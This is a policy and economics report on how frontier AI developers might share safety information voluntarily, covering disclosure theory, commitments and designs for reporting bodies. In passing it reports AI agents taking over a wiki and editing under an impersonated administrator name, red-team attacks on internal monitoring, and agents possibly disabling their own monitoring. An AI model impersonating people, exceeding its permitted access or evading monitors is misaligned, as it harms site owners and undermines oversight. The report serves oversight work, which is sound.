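# Getting AI Developers to Share Safety Information Before the Law Requires It

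## What AI developers know and who asks them to share it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed that these companies know more than anyone outside them about what their models can do, how they tested them and what has gone wrong with them. The law requires companies to share some of this information. Much of the rest reaches outsiders, if at all, through voluntary disclosure, in which a company shares information with the public or chosen recipients without a legal duty to do so.

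The California report cites ExxonMobil as a cautionary case. The company's researchers modelled the course of global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, while its public statements treated such projections as speculative. The parallel with AI is loose, since the science of AI risk is much younger and developers have fewer settled findings. But they do have the raw material that outsiders could use to form their own view.

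### What only the developer can see

Before a training run begins, the developer knows when it should start and end, how much computation it will use, what is in the data and roughly how capable the model should be. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, explains that a government with advance notice could have evaluators ready when training ends, help defend the data centre against espionage, and prepare police or public services for the release. Outsiders could also check the details against one another. Scaling laws, the empirical regularities that link a model's performance to the computation and data used to train it, imply that the length of the run, the compute, the size of the dataset and the expected capability should be consistent. If a company reported an enormous run but modest expected capability, outsiders would have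 reason to question the report. A training set with many biological sequences would also give them reason to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

Developers also use models inside the company that nobody outside can buy or examine. This internal deployment often comes before public release, and sometimes the model is never released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would need to know: how far the internal model's capabilities differ from those of the public ones, which jobs it does, whether it runs without human steering for seconds or for days, and what share of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. With this information, a regulator that could otherwise judge only the models already on sale could estimate how far an accident might spread before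 anyone caught it.

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a model and report its tests, limits and safeguards. These often leave out the detail a reader would need to dispute the company's conclusion. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites an independent analyst who studied the multiple-choice tests OpenAI used to gauge the biological risks of its o1-preview model. The analyst could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and was unsure whether OpenAI could tell. When a developer brings in outside testers, Bommasani and colleagues would want to know how long the testers had the model, who paid them and what they were free to publish. Readers need those facts to judge how much to trust a good result.

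Outsiders want to know whether a developer's safeguards, the monitoring systems and filters meant to stop misuse or catch a misbehaving model, would hold against someone determined to get around them. The company's own description is rarely enough to tell. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and assesses risk at the companies that build them, reported new vulnerabilities after people spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and again after a similar exercise at OpenAI.

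Delay in sharing information does the most harm when the information concerns an incident. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. They made some of their edits under a name that matched an administrator's except for one Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. OpenAI apparently knew of the episode many months before the public did. In that time, other developers could have searched their own logs for the same behaviour, and people who run small websites could have watched for it.

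Another relevant kind of information is how much AI is speeding up a developer's own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking this through measures such as the number of researchers, how a company divides its computing power, its use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and the number of incidents in which AI systems subverted controls. Some isolated figures are public. For example, Anthropic has said that staff who used its Mythos Preview model saw their productivity rise fourfold on average. Such information would help a government judge how much time it has, because a rule drafted on the assumption that models will improve at last year's pace may arrive too late.

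### Three recipients, and what a company risks with each

A company that plans a frontier training run already holds nearly everything on Belfield's list, and he puts the cost of documenting it at a small fraction of the cost of the run. Companies hold back because of what they would lose by revealing the information, such as a lead over rivals, a defensible position in court or their good name. How much they would lose depends heavily on who receives it.

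Published information reaches the journalists, academics and civil society groups who, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, are often the first to identify a technology's harms. It also reaches competitors, plaintiffs and attackers. Competitors can use training dates to guess when a model will be released. A list of data sources may give copyright holders evidence, and an exact description of a monitoring system can help attackers evade it. Charnock and colleagues add that publication can harm everyone, because if a company announces that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same.

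A company loses almost nothing commercially, though, by publishing what its competitors already know. Belfield notes, for example, that satellite data can often reveal how a large computing cluster gets its power, even if the owner doesn't disclose it. Bommasani and colleagues think the industry is still far from any real trade-off between openness and trade secrets, so it could become more open without harming those secrets. That seems right for general descriptions of risk and testing, but it is harder to believe for datasets, which companies have paid for and some may have reason to hide.

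A trusted intermediary is a body that receives confidential information from several companies and passes on only conclusions or agreed parts. A government institute, a nonprofit or an industry association could fill the role. The obvious danger is a leak. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper about government AI safety institutes, warns that if an institute passed test results to its foreign counterparts before a model's release, valuable information might reach economic competitors and the institute's relationship with the company would suffer. Attackers also target nonprofits. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for publicly available models and had later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. As a partial remedy, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests removing names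 from incident reports and pooling the reports before anyone else sees them.

A company may also doubt that the intermediary is neutral. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. And Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential reporting can spare a company public embarrassment but cannot stop a regulator from finding its practices inadequate.

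Rival developers could often make the best use of safety information, since they run similar systems and face the same attacks. They could also do the most commercial damage with it. According to Belfield, publishing sensitive commercial information or giving it to a government should not raise antitrust concerns, but exchanging it privately among a few competitors might, unless they share only what is necessary or go through a third party. Drawing on experience of METR's investigations, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers private exchange so difficult, socially and legally, that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly by reading published papers, system cards and risk reports. These seldom include enough detail for a rival to copy the method.

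### How an obligation can exist without a law

An expectation falls between a favour and a legal duty. It is a public demand for information, backed by reputation, customers, investors, staff or the prospect of regulation rather than by law. It binds developers only if it is definite enough for people to tell compliance from evasion, somebody checks whether developers comply, and those that refuse face consequences.

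Companies' promises to share safety information have often been weakly worded. In 2023, companies pledged to the White House that they would "work toward" sharing information about risks, which they might satisfy by holding a few meetings. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to be open with the public except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share more detailed information that they cannot publish with trusted actors such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate", and in practice each company decides what is appropriate. Companies also have their own safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. These vary a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve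 of them on how firmly they promise to share information with other companies and with governments. Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90% because they specified what they would share and with whom. Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less. Low-scoring frameworks tended to state that the company "may" share or will "aim to", or they mentioned consulting outsiders but not informing them.

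A checker can solve some of this by defining a promise more precisely after it is made. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) split the pledge on information sharing into separate items, and specified that what a company shares with other companies should go beyond what it has already made public. But outsiders can't observe a confidential exchange, so the checker depends on one of the parties to confirm that it took place. Cotra argues, more fundamentally, that companies' claims about loss of control (the danger that humans can no longer direct or stop AI systems) are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She thinks the field needs far more concrete evidence before talk of auditing makes much sense.

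Bommasani and colleagues expect that once companies disclose their safety measures and third parties verify them, those that lag behind will stand out and draw scrutiny, while those with sound practices on record will be less exposed to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues also rely on companies wanting to look best in class. Both mechanisms work only if outsiders notice that a company is withholding information. Customers and investors could not press OpenAI about the wiki until they learned that something had happened there.

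### From the 2023 pledges to December 2026

- July 2023: Leading American developers made their voluntary pledges to the White House.
- September 2023: The first safety frameworks began to appear, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).
- October 2023: President Biden's Executive Order 14110 imposed federal reporting duties on developers of the largest models, which lasted until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
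- May 2024: Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later.
- March 2025: The member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, agreed to share certain safety information with one another, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recounts.
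- September 2025: California enacted Senate Bill 53, a transparency law for frontier developers that has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.
- December 2025: METR counted twelve companies with a published safety framework.
- February and March 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, which became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).
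- July 2026: Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the American financial industry's self-regulator, an essay that Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, connects with later talks among the companies.
- September 2026: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning such a body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).
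- November 2026: Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that California still had to make sure enough information about serious incidents reached the government.

### What companies still share only by choice

State laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now cover some safety information, chiefly published frameworks, serious incidents and some reporting on internal use. They don't cover near misses and early warning signs that fall below the legal thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum opposes extending the rules to these, arguing that a broad duty to report would make serious reports harder to find and discourage companies from volunteering minor ones. The forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so this position suits them, but the argument may still be correct.

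Companies also have discretion over much of what they share about internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the California law nor the European code specifies what information about internal models a company must disclose or make public, so a company can meet its duty to report without saying how long its agents run unsupervised. The California law also doesn't directly require outside evaluation, so a developer there can decide whether anyone independent sees its internal systems. Standard measures of how far AI has taken over AI research are still mostly a proposal; *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments collect them in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Advance notice of a large training run appears to be optional again in the United States now that the federal order is gone. Rival developers share information through the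 Frontier Model Forum under a voluntary agreement.

Two questions remain open for all of this information. The first is what leads a company to share something that the law allows it to withhold. The second is whether the information it shares is true, complete and useful to the people who receive it.

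## Theory: when a competing company discloses and when it stays silent

According to economic theory, one reason a company might disclose information it could legally withhold is that outsiders may take its silence as bad news. Under strict conditions, this leads nearly every company to disclose, a process economists call unravelling. Real companies still withhold a lot, and much of the later theory tries to explain why. Most of this work is about sellers and shareholders, so an invented example helps apply it to AI.

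### How silence gives a company away

Suppose that customers, investors and regulators would value five AI labs at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 if they knew the truth about each lab's safety practices. A lab can prove its number for free or say nothing, but it cannot lie. These outsiders know the five numbers but not which lab has which, so they value every silent lab at the average of the silent ones.

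If all five labs stay silent, outsiders value each at the average, 30. Labs 40 and 50 are worth more than that, so they disclose. The average of the remaining three is 20, so Lab 30 discloses too. Outsiders then value the last two at 15, so Lab 20 also discloses. Lab 10 gains nothing by disclosing, but outsiders can now infer its value because it is the only lab still silent.

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) makes the argument with boxes of apples. A seller who states that a box holds at least six apples must have exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Buyers therefore take any vague statement at the lowest value consistent with it. Grossman showed that this pushes even a monopolist to disclose, so the pressure depends on an audience that draws the right conclusion from what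 a company leaves out, not on the company having rivals.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News*, using what he called a persuasion game. An interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, holds several pieces of data and can conceal but not misreport them. The decision maker adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any withheld information is very unfavourable, so the interested party's best response is to disclose everything.

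Both results rest on the demanding assumptions that outsiders can easily check a disclosure and that they know the company has the information. In Milgrom's basic model, they can even verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Much AI safety information resembles the doctor's claim. A developer can show which tests it ran and how the model scored, but it can't easily prove that its monitoring would catch a model trying to avoid detection.

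In Grossman's model, a warranty can substitute for disclosure when nobody can verify a product's quality. If bad products break down more often and everyone can see a breakdown, a seller who offers less than a full warranty reveals that his product is bad. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for harm. This might work for ordinary failures, but a company's promise to pay for a catastrophe is worth no more than the company's assets.

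Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports as many of the most favourable items as the buyer can absorb. The buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item he saw, so he isn't fooled, but he doesn't learn how much worse the rest is. Readers of a long system card are in a similar position if the developer chose what to put in it. They would learn more from answers to a short list of questions written by someone else.

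### When disclosure has a cost

Now suppose that a lab loses 12 by disclosing, perhaps because rivals copy its methods or lawyers use its documents. If every lab starts out silent again, Lab 50 would get 38 by disclosing, which beats the average of 30 it gets by staying silent. Lab 40 would get only 28, so at first it stays silent. Once Lab 50 discloses, the average for the silent labs falls to 25, so Lab 40 discloses too. That leaves Labs 10, 20 and 30, with an average of 20. Lab 30 would get only 18 by disclosing, so all three stay silent.

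With a cost of 4, it goes much further. Labs 50 and 40 disclose at once, Lab 30 follows because 26 is more than 20, and Lab 20 follows because 16 is more than 15. The same reasoning gives the results for other costs:

| Cost of disclosing | Labs that disclose | Value of a silent lab to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 40, 30, 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 50, 40, 30, 20 | 10 |
| 8 | 50, 40, 30 | 15 |
| 12 | 50, 40 | 20 |
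| 16 | 50 | 25 |
| More than 20 | None | 30 |

Robert Verrecchia put this idea into a formal model in 1983. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's notes for a Stanford course, gives a simplified version. A company discloses if its value is at least some threshold T, where T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]. The disclosure cost is c, and E[x | x ≤ T] is the average value of all companies below the threshold. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. If values are spread evenly upwards from a lowest value a, the threshold is a plus twice the disclosure cost, or T = a + 2c. For the five labs, that gives a threshold of 34 when the cost is 12 and 18 when it is 4, which matches the table.

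Silence is much harder to interpret once disclosure has a cost. At a cost of 12, the silent labs include both Lab 10, which is reckless, and Lab 30, which is as good as the average lab. An outsider therefore can't tell from silence alone whether a lab is reckless.

The equation can also have more than one solution, which affects whether an expectation of disclosure can work without a law. At a cost of 12, suppose outsiders had valued silent labs at 15 from the start. Lab 30 would then gain by disclosing, since 18 is more than 15. Only Labs 10 and 20 would stay silent, and their average is 15, so outsiders would have no reason to change their valuation. A stronger expectation could therefore lead a third lab to disclose without reducing anyone's disclosure cost. The labs would be unlikely to ask for this, because Smith proves that when two such outcomes exist, the one with less disclosure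 is at least as good for every company and better for some. In the example, Labs 10, 20 and 30 all do better with less disclosure, and the top two get the same either way. Pressure for more disclosure would have to come from outside the industry.

Disclosure costs can also shrink with time. Zhu notes in slides on Verrecchia's paper that the disclosure threshold falls as the cost falls, which might help explain why companies delay reports. The details of an AI developer's training run are probably most sensitive before the model comes out. Expecting companies to publish after a fixed delay would cost them less than expecting them to publish immediately, but the information would come too late to help anyone who needed to prepare.

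### What a confidential channel could change

A trusted intermediary might lower the cost without a delay by examining each lab in private and announcing only the lab's number, so that rivals, attackers and plaintiffs never see the details. If this cuts the cost from 12 to 4, Labs 30 and 20 now take part, and outsiders can tell all five labs apart.

This assumes that outsiders trust the intermediary's verdict as much as the documents themselves. Suppose instead that the verdict moves them only halfway from the value they put on silence to the value the intermediary announces. Labs 50 and 40 then do better by publishing in full. Lab 30 still gains slightly from the channel, getting 21 against 20 for silence, but Lab 20 would get 13.5 against 15, so it does not use the channel. If outsiders move only a quarter of the way, Lab 30 does not use it either, and the channel brings in no additional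 labs. An intermediary with a weak reputation may therefore achieve nothing, even if it keeps every secret.

A fully believed intermediary would also draw some labs away from publishing. Labs 50 and 40, which used to publish everything at a cost of 12, would each save 8 by moving to the channel. The public would then get a verdict instead of documents, and independent researchers would lose material they could have checked themselves.

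Theory gives little direct guidance on this trade-off. In *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022) point out that economists have mostly studied whether, what and how companies disclose, and have neglected to whom they disclose. The costs of 12 and 4 are invented too. Nobody has measured what a frontier developer would lose by publishing a given document, or how much of that loss a confidential channel would prevent.

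### When outsiders cannot tell what the company knows

Companies sometimes withhold information even when disclosing it would not hurt their business. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who are reluctant to release facts that would move the share price but leave the firm's future earnings unchanged. In the model that grew out of this work, as Smith presents it, a manager may have no information and be unable to prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pretend to have no information.

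In the five-lab example with free disclosure, some labs may have no number to show because they never ran the tests. Untested labs are worth 30 on average. If each lab has an even chance of being untested, and Labs 10 and 20 also stay silent, outsiders value a silent lab at about 26, which is more than either could get by disclosing. If the chance of being untested is only one in ten, Lab 20 discloses, only Lab 10 hides its result, and the value of a silent lab falls to about 17.

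In this model, a company with above-average news always discloses. So when a developer that probably has good results stays silent, a disclosure cost is the more likely explanation. Smith similarly argues that when managers of ordinary firms clearly have the information, costs usually explain their silence better. A frontier developer clearly knows how it divides its computing power between products and research, but outsiders have more reason to wonder whether it has tested if its internal agents could disable their own monitoring. An intermediary could reduce that doubt by confirming only that the test took place. Rivals would learn very little, but a developer with a bad result would find it harder to pass for one that had never run the test.

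The model also helps explain why pressure to disclose could discourage companies from testing. Staying silent is worth about 26 to a lab. If the lab tests and reveals only good news, it can expect about 34, a gain of more than 8 before the cost of the test. If every result is bound to come out, through a leak, a lawsuit or a reporting rule, the lab can expect 30, and the gain falls to about 4. A test that costs more than this is no longer worth running. The incentive is weaker still if a bad result would oblige the company to delay a release, or would later prove in court that it knew of a danger.

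Demanding that a developer publish whatever it finds may therefore lead it to look less hard. Demanding that it run specific tests and publish the results avoids this, provided that someone can tell whether it ran them properly. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers also test for reasons the example leaves out, such as finding faults before their customers do.

### Audiences that do not read silence as bad news

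Unravelling depends on outsiders being sceptical of silence. Suppose that disclosure is free and every lab has been tested, but half the audience draws no conclusion from silence and values any silent lab at 30. The other half reasons correctly. If Labs 10 and 20 stay silent, the first half values them at 30 and the second at 15, for an average of 22.5, so both labs do better than if they disclosed. If nobody in the audience draws any conclusion from silence, only Labs 40 and 50 gain by disclosing.

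Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it. A receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't shown. The experimenters also asked players what they believed, which let them separate careless choices from mistaken beliefs.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much each sender withheld was strongly related to how that sender expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted in line with their own beliefs, but many believed that undisclosed information was better than it was, as the senders who withheld it had correctly expected.

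Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when players did not get repeated feedback. Readers of AI system cards are in much the same position. When a developer leaves out a test, they seldom learn the result later, so they have few chances to find out how suspicious they should have been. An outside body could provide some of that feedback by investigating old omissions and reporting what had been left out. But a simple game can't show how investors or regulators behave when they have staff, time and a lot at stake, and they may well be more sceptical than the players were.

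*Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist some of whose customers don't know that its product might be harmful. The larger the unaware share, the less likely the firm is to disclose, because it doesn't want to alert people who weren't worried. This could apply even to a developer with good controls on its internal agents. Most customers have probably never considered what those agents do, and they might first learn of the risk from a reassuring report. Journalists and researchers who explain a danger in general terms may therefore increase disclosure, even if they know nothing about a particular company.

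Managers forecast poor results more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain, according to estimates by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. The basic models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price, but managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit if they withhold bad news. An AI developer that expects to deal with the same regulators and customers for years has similar reasons to be candid.

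### What a certifier would choose to reveal

In the confidential channel described above, an intermediary announced each lab's exact number. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, asked what a profit-seeking intermediary would choose to reveal. He found that in a class of settings, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that it can still keep a large share of the gains.

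The five labs show how this can happen. Suppose that they can't prove their own quality, and that a single certifier charges each customer the same fee. If it publishes exact numbers, weak labs won't pay much, and the most it can earn is 45, by charging 15 to Labs 30, 40 and 50. Now suppose that it instead certifies any lab worth at least 10. All five qualify, so outsiders value a certified lab at 30, and they would assume that a lab without a certificate is worth only 10. Each lab will therefore pay up to 20 for a certificate. The certifier earns 100 without telling outsiders anything new.

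This result depends on several assumptions, and AI assessment fits some of them better than others.

Lizzeri also shows that competition among intermediaries can lead them to reveal everything. But few organisations can currently assess a frontier developer from the inside, and a single industry body would be closer to Lizzeri's monopoly case.

*Flat fees.* *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier can earn the same maximum profit with full disclosure if its fee depends on which certificate it awards. In the example, it would charge Lab 50 a fee of 40, Lab 40 a fee of 30 and so on down to nothing for Lab 10, which again adds up to 100. With a flat fee, it can earn that much only by grouping weak sellers with strong ones. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, reformers wanted credit rating agencies to charge flat fees, since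 agencies that earned more from better ratings had a motive to inflate them. Pollrich and Strausz leave that motive out of their model. Their result shows that a flat fee can't guarantee an informative report, but it is a poor argument for paying AI assessors more for good verdicts, because the assessors would have the same motive to inflate them.

Lizzeri's original model assumes that sellers can't improve their product. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let the seller choose quality and found that a certifier raises it, though not as far as full information would. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) explains the difference. When quality depends on effort, a certifier has to reveal something, because otherwise producers have no incentive to make that effort. AI developers can improve their safety practices, so the model with chosen quality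 suits them better than the original.

Risk-neutral buyers care only about average quality, not its spread. Quesada and Peyrache's *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission* extends Lizzeri's model and finds that with such buyers the intermediary can't increase the total gains from trade. A government worried about a rare disaster cares a great deal about the worst lab, so it would have a use for information that doesn't change the average.

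A nonprofit or government assessor needn't maximise its income, but it may still prefer coarse grades. *Coarse Grades* notes that pass-or-fail certifiers, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. It also compares two American energy labels. The voluntary one, Energy Star, shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory one, EnergyGuide, gives the product's energy use and expected cost.

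A certifier may have to use coarse grades to get more sellers to take part. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, find that a profit-maximising certifier leaves some sellers untested. Buyers can't tell these from sellers who are hiding a bad result, which recreates the doubt that Dye described. A regulator who wanted to maximise market transparency would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would then take it. The same may be true of an AI assessor that relies on volunteers. If taking part costs 8 and the assessor announces exact numbers, Lab 20 stays away. If it announces only whether a lab reaches 20, Lab 20 has good reason to join. Outsiders then learn which lab is the worst, but they can no longer tell Lab 50 from Lab 20.

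It also matters who requests the assessment. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, note that sellers use certification as a signal. If labs are known to request assessments, outsiders can infer something about a lab that doesn't. They can't if assessments happen only when a customer or regulator pays for them, or if the assessor lets companies leave an assessment without anyone outside being told. With such a silent exit, a lab that quit after a bad preliminary finding would look just like one that never applied.

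### When the audience includes rivals

So far rivals have mattered only as a source of disclosure costs, but they may also change their behaviour in response to what they learn. In Smith's summary of work on product markets, the effect depends on whether good news for one firm is also good news for its competitors. A company has good reason to reveal that it has cut its own costs, because rivals may respond by producing less. It tends to keep quiet about strong demand for a product that they all sell, because rivals may respond by producing more. Smith groups significant technological progress with cost cuts. That may be wrong for frontier AI, where news that one developer is ahead could lead the others to speed up.

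*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is a success with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

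A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that differences in capability matter more than what a team can gain by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then worked out how much safety teams choose when each is doing the best it can given the others' choices:

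- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety if that is greater than 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk.
- If everyone knows everything, the strongest team wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to 1. A leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay in front.

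Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for three sample cases:

| Case | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. But once teams know their own capability, learning about rivals can reduce the danger. In the last row, where enmity is low and capability matters little, open information is safer than private information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more in such situations and to guard their knowledge in others. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which matters because lower enmity reduces the danger in all three scenarios.

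The model covers only information about capability. Teams in it never disclose their precautions or report accidents, so the result is not an argument against sharing incident reports or the details of a safeguard. It does apply to advance notice of training runs, results of dangerous-capability tests and figures on how fast AI is accelerating a company's research, since rivals can use these to judge how close they are to the company. An intermediary could pass this information to a government and keep it from competitors. This is a better argument for confidentiality than protecting trade secrets, because the public also benefits when rivals lack this information.

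The safest case is probably no longer possible. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that researchers didn't know how hard AI would be and so were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities. Today developers test their own models extensively and can try their rivals' public ones. The main thing they can still hide from each other is the strength of models in internal deployment.

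The model is also very simple, as its authors acknowledge. It has one race, one winner and one choice of safety level, and they suggest adding uncertain information, levels of enmity that vary between teams and a process that unfolds over time. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader wanted a term for a government regulator. The discussion also raised the point that teams may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work well in the real world. In the original model, every precaution reduces a team's lead. If some precautions improve the product, a team would take those even with a rival close behind, and telling it about the rival would do less damage. Developers would still have a reason to skimp on precautions that protect outsiders but don't improve the product.

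## Proposed designs for a trusted reporting body

A trusted intermediary without legal power can only ask AI developers for information. Since 2023, researchers have proposed in some detail what it should ask, when, and what it should do with the answers. Most would give the details to a few recipients and at most a summary to everyone else. They disagree about timing and how much the public should see, and the earlier proposals offer little recourse if a company refuses.

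### What to ask

In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023), Mulani and Whittlestone suggested a voluntary pilot in which companies would send a British government office "training run reports" on only two subjects, capability tests and computing power. Each report would list every test the company had run, including tests of skill at cyberattacks and weapon design, and who ran them. It would also give the training time and the number, type and location of the chips. Three companies had just promised the government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone thought this couldn't replace the reports. Officials couldn't run every test themselves, some facts can't be learned by using a model, and early access comes only once a model exists.

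*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies report much more. They would report near misses as well as accidents, and list known flaws in the software used for training, with their reasons for using it anyway. They would also describe occasions when their own safety procedures didn't work or when staff never adopted them, which few companies would volunteer.

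Belfield proposes asking a company to state, before training begins, which internal teams and outside organisations will test the model, what resources they will have and for how many weeks. The answers are useful mainly because, once the model is released, outsiders can compare them with what happened.

For internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues drew up fifteen questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. They expect companies to object to some, so they picked out four that they think offer the most benefit for the least burden:

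- Which worrying model behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How far do the internal model's capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal model?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

A company could answer the first three with a few paragraphs of general description, but the last is harder to evade because it requires a number.

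METR set out its views in a June 2025 post, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* It later sent Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a detailed questionnaire on capabilities, internal use and monitoring. All four responded, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that their answers contained information missing from public documents. So a voluntary questionnaire can produce new information, at least from companies that have already agreed to take part.

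### When to ask

Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that a company file a report before training a model, update it periodically during training, and report again before and after release. They wanted at least a month's notice of both the training run and the release. Kolt and colleagues left the timing open. They asked whether a company should report a set number of days before release or when a model crosses some capability threshold, and noted that thresholds may be harder to define.

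If developers report only when they release a model, models that are never released go unreported, and reports on the others can come late. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Transformer, wants companies to disclose a breakthrough capability soon after they notice it, so that the public has longer to prepare. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer report whenever its use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

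Someone then has to decide what counts as significant. Charnock and colleagues mention a recent suggestion to base this on the company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company would have to report any change that undermines its last published safety case. If little has changed, the quarterly report can mostly reaffirm the old argument. Charnock and colleagues admit that frequent triggers might tempt companies to rush their reports.

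For a body without legal power, a fixed reporting date matters more than a rule that certain changes trigger a report, because outsiders can see that a company has missed a deadline but can't see an internal change it chose not to report. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would address this with embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They want evaluators there continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents, and regard periodic visits as a stopgap.

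### Who sees the answers

Kolt and colleagues would decide who sees information based on its content. Only governments would see how a company trains its models. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would all see information about risks, incidents and safeguards. To protect companies' reputations, developers and experts could receive some of the more damaging reports without the company's name, but governments would see the name. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may be able to guess the company from the tests it ran, which seems likely when so few companies train frontier models. Some information is also hard to categorise. An advanced method for controlling a model's behaviour is a safeguard, but it may also be part of what makes the model commercially valuable.

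Belfield suggests sometimes giving recipients different levels of detail about the same thing. For example, a company could tell the public that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached.

Limiting the number of people who see the material helps protect it. Mulani and Whittlestone imagined a team of one policy manager and two technical experts. The team and the companies would agree on rules for what a recipient may do with each item, similar to the Traffic Light Protocol that the US cybersecurity agency uses. Embedded assessment reduces how much material leaves the company. Evaluators can work on company-managed devices, and their contracts can limit what they take away and require them to wait before joining a competitor.

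*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most elaborate division of who sees what. The company and the body that licenses evaluators would see the full report. A customer using the model would get the findings about its own use, without the developer's trade secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous totals across many evaluations, and the public would get a short statement in a fixed format.

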